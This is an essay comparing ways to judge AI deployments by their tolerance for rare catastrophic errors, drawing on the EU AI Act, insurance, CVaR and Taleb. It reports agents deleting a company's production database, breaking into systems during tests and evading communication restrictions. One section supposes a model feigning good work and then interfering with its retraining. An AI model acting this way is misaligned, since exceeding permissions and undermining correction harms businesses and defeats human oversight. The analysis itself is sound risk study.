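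A policy with only that trigger would be nearly useless to system B's owner, because B's $10 million errors hardly affect its accuracy. Insurance against rare, severe failures has to be triggered by the loss itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another startup, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against a safety standard. This combination could give companies a financial reason to limit what their agents can do, provided the auditors check the agents' permissions as well as their average scores.

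Exclusions protect insurers but don't make the AI safer. If an uninsured company goes bankrupt after a disaster, the people it harmed may get little or nothing.

### Four uses compared

| Use | EU AI Act | Medical matrix and FDA | Liability insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Usually not high-risk. The company must disclose that it is AI and obey the bans on harmful manipulation and exploiting vulnerable people | Outside both, unless the company offers it to treat or prevent an illness | New exclusions can remove cover for injuries and deaths |
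| Coding agent with access to production systems | Usually not high-risk | Outside both, though a medical device containing its code is regulated | General policies usually exclude lost data. A technology or cyber policy may pay if it has no AI exclusion |
| Support bot | Usually not high-risk. The company must disclose that it is AI | Outside both, unless the company offers it for a medical purpose | A professional policy may cover wrong advice. Some AI policies cover a fall in accuracy |
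| Medical scribe | Usually not high-risk if it only writes notes. Probably high-risk if it suggests diagnoses | Usually outside both if it only writes notes. Suggestions about care may bring it within them | The clinician's malpractice policy may pay, depending on its exclusions |

The Act and the medical schemes overlap in much of this table. They all rely heavily on the developer's stated purpose for the product, and they become stricter when software directly influences a medical decision. Insurers also consider purpose, but they have more reason than regulators to ask how much a loss would cost and whether other clients use the same model.

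None of the four uses is high-risk in its basic form under the Act, but companion chatbots and coding agents have been involved in some of the worst reported failures. Small differences can change the classification. The Act lists systems that infer emotions from biometric data as high-risk, so a companion that detects sadness in a user's voice could qualify, while one that detects despair in typed messages would not, although the typed words may be better evidence of danger.

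### Severe failures that the list misses

The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database probably wouldn't have been classed as high-risk either. For critical infrastructure, the Commission's draft counts only safety components that protect against physical harm or damage. AI that controls a data centre's fire alarm is therefore high-risk, while AI that handles its trouble tickets is not. The draft doesn't discuss an agent that can erase every customer's data, but it seems closer to the AI that handles trouble tickets.

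For elections, the list covers only systems that providers intend to use to influence the outcome, so it leaves out a chatbot that mistakenly gives voters the wrong polling date. The Act also exempts most research and testing before release, so it might not cover an unreleased agent like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, even if the server were in Europe.

For regulated products, the Act has a second test that covers more of these failures. A system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, even if the provider intended it for another purpose. The Commission's draft gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy isn't a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if a malfunction could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. AI that only schedules the heating is not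 a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

This test starts from the worst plausible error, as does an assessment of how well a use tolerates rare catastrophic errors. But the Act applies the test only to regulated products and doesn't count purely financial loss. Extending it to other software would cover some companion chatbots, since the draft recognises serious harm to mental health, but would still exclude an agent that could bankrupt a company.

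When the Commission adds uses to the list, it has to consider how widely people use a system, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how reversible the outcome would be. These are largely the factors that determine tail tolerance. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and companion chatbots and general coding agents don't seem to fit any of them. To cover them, legislators would probably have to amend the Act itself. New York and California have passed separate laws for companion chatbots.

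### The case for sorting by listed use

A list of high-risk uses makes classification predictable. A company that builds software to score exams knows before it writes any code that the system will be high-risk, and the classification is the same in every EU country. An inspector can check it against the company's advertising and instructions without estimating any probabilities. If each company had to estimate its own rate of rare catastrophic failures instead, it would have an incentive to choose a low figure, and nobody could disprove a claimed rate of one in a billion from a few thousand tests.

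Listing uses also covers harms that are neither rare nor sudden. Software that slightly favours men in every hiring decision may never make one catastrophic error, but it can treat thousands of women unfairly. A scheme based only on rare catastrophic errors might well put this software in the safest class.

### The case against it

The list works best when a product keeps the purpose it had at release, but general-purpose models often don't. Character.AI's users turned a video game character into a therapist, and the same assistant can be used to write poems and screen job applicants.

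Under the Commission's draft, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers of general-purpose AI mention uses such as recruitment in their marketing.

This closes a loophole, but it could make the categories less useful. Most general assistants will be high-risk, including those that people use mainly for recipes and emails, unless their providers exclude every listed use. Assistants whose providers consistently exclude those uses won't be high-risk, even though some employers will predictably use them to screen applicants anyway. The Act requires providers to plan for foreseeable misuse, but only under its rules for high-risk systems.

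An employer who repurposes an assistant in this way can take on the provider's legal responsibilities, so regulators have someone to pursue. Private individuals have no such duties. When a teenager starts using an entertainment chatbot as a therapist, the company's stated purpose for it doesn't change, so its legal class usually doesn't either.

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, according to their capabilities and regardless of use. This approach may reduce dangers that come from the model itself, but it can't distinguish between two companies that use the same model when only one has backups the agent can't access.

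## Should tail tolerance replace average accuracy as the basis for deployment?

Suppose a company can deploy the same AI agent in two ways. Under a cautious plan, staff approve the riskiest actions, and the delays and ordinary errors cost $2 million a year for certain. Under a fast plan, the agent acts alone. Ordinary errors cost $0.5 million a year, and there is a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster costing another $100 million. The agent is equally accurate under both plans, so the company can't choose between the plans by comparing accuracy.

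### Three decision rules

| Rule | Cautious plan | Fast plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | $2 million | $1.5 million | Fast |
| Lowest average loss in the worst 1 percent of years | $2 million | $100.5 million | Cautious |
| Chance of ruin below 1 in 1,000 a year, for a firm with $50 million in reserve | None | 1 in 100 | Cautious |
| The same limit, for a firm with $1 billion in reserve | None | None | Either |

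The fast plan saves $1.5 million in 99 years out of 100 and costs an extra $98.5 million in the other. A firm with $1 billion can pay for the bad year, so it should probably take the fast plan. A firm with $50 million would go bankrupt in the bad year. In 2012, a faulty software update lost Knight Capital, a large trader of American shares, more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and the firm avoided bankruptcy only because investors rescued it.

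If 100 small firms each take the fast plan for one year, about one of them fails. A single firm that takes it for 100 years has a 63 percent chance of failing at some point, after which it saves nothing. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who studies rare events, argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that people should ignore an average across many cases when it doesn't match what happens to a single case over time. That is good advice for the firm, but a regulator responsible for all 100 firms has more reason to care about the average.

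Bankruptcy also distorts the small firm's incentives. The firm can't lose more than its $50 million, so its own expected loss under the fast plan is only about $1 million a year, and its customers and creditors bear the rest. A limit on the chance of ruin therefore protects those people only if someone outside the firm enforces it.

### Averaging the worst cases

The second rule in the table uses conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst 10 percent of cases, or another stated share. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with scores instead of losses. A system scores 0 on 4 percent of runs, 0.5 on 8 percent and 1 on the rest, for an overall average of 0.92. The worst 10 percent of runs are the 4 percent that score 0 and another 6 percent that score 0.5, so their average is 0.3.

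For the fast plan, the average loss in the worst share α of years, in millions of dollars, is

0.5 + (0.01 × 100) / α,

as long as α is at least 1 percent. That gives 100.5 for the worst 1 percent, 10.5 for the worst 10 percent, and 1.5, the expected loss, for all years together. The cautious plan comes out ahead whenever the company looks at the worst two thirds of years or fewer.

Conditional value at risk gives much less weight to very rare disasters. If the $100 million disaster had a 1-in-100,000 chance each year, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of years would be only $0.6 million, because nearly all of those years would be ordinary ones. Bourigault and colleagues prove more generally that when failures are rarer than the chosen share (here 1 percent), the measure rises and falls with the overall average.

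This happens with systems A and B from the earlier example, which both make errors on 1 percent of tasks. The worst 1 percent of tasks cost an average of $5 with A and about $1,005 with B. That makes B about 200 times worse, the same ratio as for expected loss, so the extra calculation adds nothing. To isolate B's $10 million error, its owner would have to look at the worst one in a million tasks, which requires far more data.

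Somebody also has to choose what share of outcomes counts as the tail. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that users can set to different levels of conditional value at risk, but it gives no rule for choosing the level for a particular deployment.

A company choosing between models may make much the same choice whether it compares their average results or their worst ones. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, had three AI judges score the answers of 11 models to 901 socially sensitive prompts. They propose setting a limit on average harm in the worst 5 percent of prompts and rejecting any model above it, however good its overall average. Ranking the models by overall average gives almost the same order as ranking them by the worst 5 percent, with only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changing places, although the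 researchers argue that averages hide large differences in the tail. However, their scores measure how offensive or misleading an answer is, and can't represent one error that does two million times as much damage as another.

### Taleb's fourth quadrant

After the 2008 banking crisis, Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, proposed sorting decisions by whether their payoffs are simple or complex and whether the underlying distribution has thin or fat tails. A payoff is simple if it matters only whether something is true or false, as in a bet on an election, and complex if the size of the gain or loss matters too. Tails are thin if no single case can change the total much, and fat if one case can dominate it. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), an essay for general readers, Taleb points out that adding the heaviest person in the world to a group of 1,000 barely changes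 their total weight, while adding Bill Gates greatly increases their total wealth.

| | Simple payoff | Complex payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | First quadrant: forecasts are safe | Second quadrant: statistical methods mostly work |
| Fat or unknown tails | Third quadrant: errors do little harm | Fourth quadrant: estimates are dangerous |

Average accuracy treats every task as having a simple payoff, in which an answer is either right or wrong and the severity of an error doesn't matter. In Taleb's example, people can reasonably take a harmless medicine that fails 5 percent of the time, but would be foolish to play Russian roulette with a 5 percent chance of dying.

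Fat tails also mean that disasters have no typical size. With thin tails, values above a high threshold exceed it only slightly. Taleb looked at large price movements in 43 economic variables, measured in multiples of the average movement, and found a different pattern. Those above 5 averaged 6.5, those above 10 averaged 13.9, and those above 20 averaged 35.9, though there were only six above 20. A company that has survived a $1 million error therefore can't assume that the next bad one will be about the same size.

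A serious problem with conditional value at risk is that it averages losses in the part of the distribution where the data are least informative. Taleb found that changing one parameter slightly, by less than the usual error in estimating it, could increase the expected loss beyond a threshold more than tenfold.

Taleb's main advice is to change the payoff instead of improving the forecast. If a firm caps its losses, it no longer needs to know the shape of the loss distribution above the cap. A daily refund limit caps losses from a support agent, and narrow permissions cap losses from a coding agent.

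The evidence for this comes from markets, and nobody has shown that losses from AI errors follow the same pattern. Many of these losses are naturally limited. A parcel-tracking bot, for example, can't cost a shop very much, however badly it fails. Taleb also treats unknown tails as fat ones, which is prudent for an agent with broad access but would put nearly every new use of AI in the fourth quadrant. A company can often move a use out of that quadrant just by working out the largest loss the system's permissions allow.

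Taleb and colleagues go further in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm that people can recover from, but want society to avoid systemic, irreversible ruin "at all costs". A bankruptcy ruins the firm but is local harm for society, so it wouldn't justify a ban. The rule is hard to follow when every option carries some chance of ruin. For example, rejecting an AI system that might help stop a pandemic also carries some catastrophic risk.

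### Is expected loss enough?

One objection to tail tolerance is that companies may only need to switch from average accuracy to expected loss, which already counts severity. The objection is largely correct, as the comparison of systems A and B showed. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, complains that economists and decision scientists too often use success at yes-or-no predictions as a proxy for real gains and losses. When errors are small and spread over many tasks, expected loss is all a company needs.

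A low expected loss is not enough for the small firm, because it can't survive a disaster to benefit from the average. Expected loss can also depend on a probability that nobody knows. The fast plan is better only if the yearly chance of disaster, p, is below 1.5 percent, the point at which 0.5 + 100p equals 2. By the rule of three, the company would need 200 years without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the chance is below 1.5 percent.

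Making the disaster less severe makes the decision much less sensitive to the estimate of its chance. If separate backups cut the cost of the disaster from $100 million to $20 million, the fast plan stays better until the chance of disaster reaches 7.5 percent. The true chance could then be seven times the company's estimate of 1 percent without changing the decision.

The two approaches work well together. A company can first reject any plan that is too likely to cause a loss it couldn't survive or unacceptable harm to other people, and then choose the remaining plan with the lowest expected loss. The small firm would reject the fast plan without backups. It would adopt the plan with backups, because it could survive a $20 million loss and its expected loss would be only $0.7 million a year.

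### What does caution cost?

Refusing to deploy an AI system can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) argues that driverless cars could save tens of thousands of lives a year and that people resist them partly because they overestimate their own driving. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) also criticises resistance to cars that are safer than human drivers, although it accepts that slowing a technology down can provide valuable time.

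Deciding only by tail risk can do great harm. Imagine a country where human drivers kill 40,000 people a year. Driverless cars would kill 10,000, but each year there would also be a 1 percent chance of a faulty update that killed another 100,000. Driverless cars would therefore kill 11,000 people a year on average, and 110,000 in the worst 1 percent of years. A government that looked only at those worst years would keep human drivers, and 29,000 more people would die in an average year.

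The country has a third option. If the manufacturer sends each update to 1 percent of the cars first, many faults will show up before they can kill anything like 100,000 people. Concern about rare catastrophic errors is most useful when it leads to a change like this instead of a ban.

A fair comparison also needs the human error rate, which varies enormously between jobs. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) estimates that if American drivers make 100 decisions per mile and cause one death per 100 million miles, they make a fatal mistake in about one decision in 10 billion. One commenter replied that most driving decisions aren't matters of life and death, because the driver can correct a bad one with the next. Another pointed out that people have designed everyday jobs around human mistakes, so an AI system in the same job may cause new kinds of accident. The estimate is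 very rough, but it shows why a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time can be far worse than a person at a job like driving. A model with that accuracy may be far better than a person at diagnosis, since the clinicians in Nairobi made diagnostic errors in about a third of visits.

### Deciding without a known failure rate

If nobody can measure how often a system fails catastrophically, a rule based on failure rates might forbid every use where a disaster is conceivable, or forbid nothing if people are free to guess the rate.

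*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments can't base AI policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Insurers can set car premiums from records of past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. AI catastrophes have no comparable records and no precise model, so experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. However, the essay is discussing threats to civilisation. Deleted databases and mistaken refunds are more ordinary, and records of them are accumulating.

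Measurement is also improving. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. The researchers adjust the model's internal activity so that it gives such answers more often, then sample from this unsafe version. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a search for severe behaviour that tracks how likely each prompt is, so developers can compare models by tail risk. The researchers found such behaviour in all 12 models they tested, though for the two most advanced they looked only at excessively long answers. Both methods require someone to define the bad behaviour in advance.

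A company can do a lot without any estimate of the failure rate. Once it has worked out the tolerable rate, the rule of three gives the number of clean tests needed to support it. For the four coding tasks compared earlier, the numbers are

- 1,500 for changing a prototype
- 150,000 for altering a live database with separate backups
- 15 million for altering the same database when the agent can delete the backups
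- 300 million for writing a medical pump's software.

A developer can easily run 1,500 tests. Nobody should run 15 million tests on the database when moving the backups takes far less work. The pump needs other evidence, such as careful review and long trials before any patient uses it. So the rule allows some uses but puts a heavy burden on those whose worst error is enormous and impossible to contain, similar to the burden aircraft manufacturers already accept.

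### Domains and tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor also think it may be a mistake to label whole domains, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk, because the tasks within a domain can differ far more than the domains do. They contrast automated decisions about people, which are highly consequential, with optical character recognition (turning a picture of a page into text), which is relatively innocuous.

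This is a good objection to sorting by domain, but not to sorting by use. But even character recognition can be dangerous in some uses. If it drops the decimal point from a claim for $1,000.00, and the insurer pays claims automatically, the customer receives $100,000. The insurer has to know how the text will be used to judge how harmless the task is.

A large company may have thousands of uses of AI. It can save effort by grouping them according to the worst action their permissions allow, rather than sorting each one separately. For example, assistants that can only read public documents might go in one group, and those that can send payments in another.

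### Why low-stakes labels fail

A use that was low-stakes at launch can become higher-stakes in at least four ways, even if the model stays the same.

- Users bring serious problems, as when Character.AI's customers turned a video game character into a therapist.
- Volume grows, so that a single flattering update to ChatGPT could reach about 500 million weekly users.
- Permissions expand, as when a coding agent found a token that let it delete PocketOS's production data.
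- People reuse outputs where more depends on them, as when a clinician chooses a drug on the basis of an AI scribe's note.

Growth in volume raises n in the formula for the tolerable rate, and the other three changes usually raise L. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 tasks a day, its worst error costs $100, and its owner accepts $1,000 a day in losses from such errors. The tolerable rate is then one such error in 1,000 tasks. If volume grows tenfold and a new permission raises the cost of the worst error to $10,000, the tolerable rate falls to one in a million, even though the model and its accuracy on the old tests have not changed.

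These changes are hard to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the spread of AI companions, and some of the harm from flattering chatbots, surprised most observers. A company should therefore treat a low-stakes label as temporary. It could review the label whenever volume grows tenfold or the system gains a permission, and regularly read a sample of conversations to see what people actually use the system for.

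### When a model has aims of its own

In Christiano's low-stakes setting, no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, and no AI system can seize resources or corrupt its own retraining before people can react. The definition is useful because developers in such a setting don't have to foresee every strange input. They can train the model on the situations that arise and accept some mistakes in the meantime.

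Over T decisions, the total loss compared with a model that always did what people wanted should grow no faster than

ρk√T,

apart from a constant. Here ρ is again the most that one decision can matter, and k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. If ρ is $5 and k is 100, the formula gives $50,000 after 10,000 decisions, or $5 each. After a million decisions it gives $500,000, or 50 cents each. The average cost of learning keeps falling. With system B's ρ of $10 million, the figure after a million decisions would be a trillion dollars, which is no reassurance at all. Christiano notes that the guarantee holds for simpler learning problems, and expects something similar for neural networks without being able to prove it.

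For an ordinary tool, ρ depends on the task, but if a capable model pursued its own aims, ρ would depend on everything the model could reach. Such a model might summarise meetings perfectly for a year, because good work kept it in use, and then use its network access to steal money or interfere with its retraining. Because the model would choose when to fail, its failure would not be a random event with a steady probability, and a million good summaries would be very weak evidence of safety. Interfering with retraining would also remove the means of correction that makes the setting low-stakes.

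Recent incidents give this worry some support. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face during a test. In other tests, agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository while trying to upload malicious code. These incidents happened during tests, and a test in a closed environment looks like one of the safest uses of a model. The agents were apparently trying to succeed at their assigned tasks, so the incidents aren't evidence that models have lasting aims of their own.

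### Does safety slow adoption anyway?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns already slow the adoption of AI wherever errors have serious consequences. They once listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. Epic's sepsis model did well in the company's own tests partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that is of little use for an early warning.

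Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow progress is self-driving cars. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved within hours by playing against itself, but cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar cycle, because developers could expand each round of road tests only as far as safety allowed. Caution also seems to have helped companies compete. Waymo, which deployed its cars conservatively, became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that other AI systems will also have to be proven in less critical work before anyone trusts them with consequential decisions.

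If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, companies already take tail tolerance into account, and a formal rule would add little. Their argument fits driving and aviation well, because crashes are visible and regulators can ground a careless operator. It fits companion chatbots less well. Narayanan and Kapoor describe social media as a case where market forces weren't enough, because it is hard to show that a product caused a particular harm. Coding agents are another exception, since users gave them access to production databases within a few years, although one bad command could destroy a business. Even where a system must first do well at minor work, a clean record there is limited evidence about rare failures.

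Kapoor and Narayanan now say they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still think known security methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. They find it encouraging that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds that their framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves.

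Their optimism depends on early failures being small enough to learn from, as they have been with driverless cars, where one crash could lead a regulator to suspend a whole fleet. That would not hold for a use of AI whose first serious failure was irreversible and affected millions of people at once.
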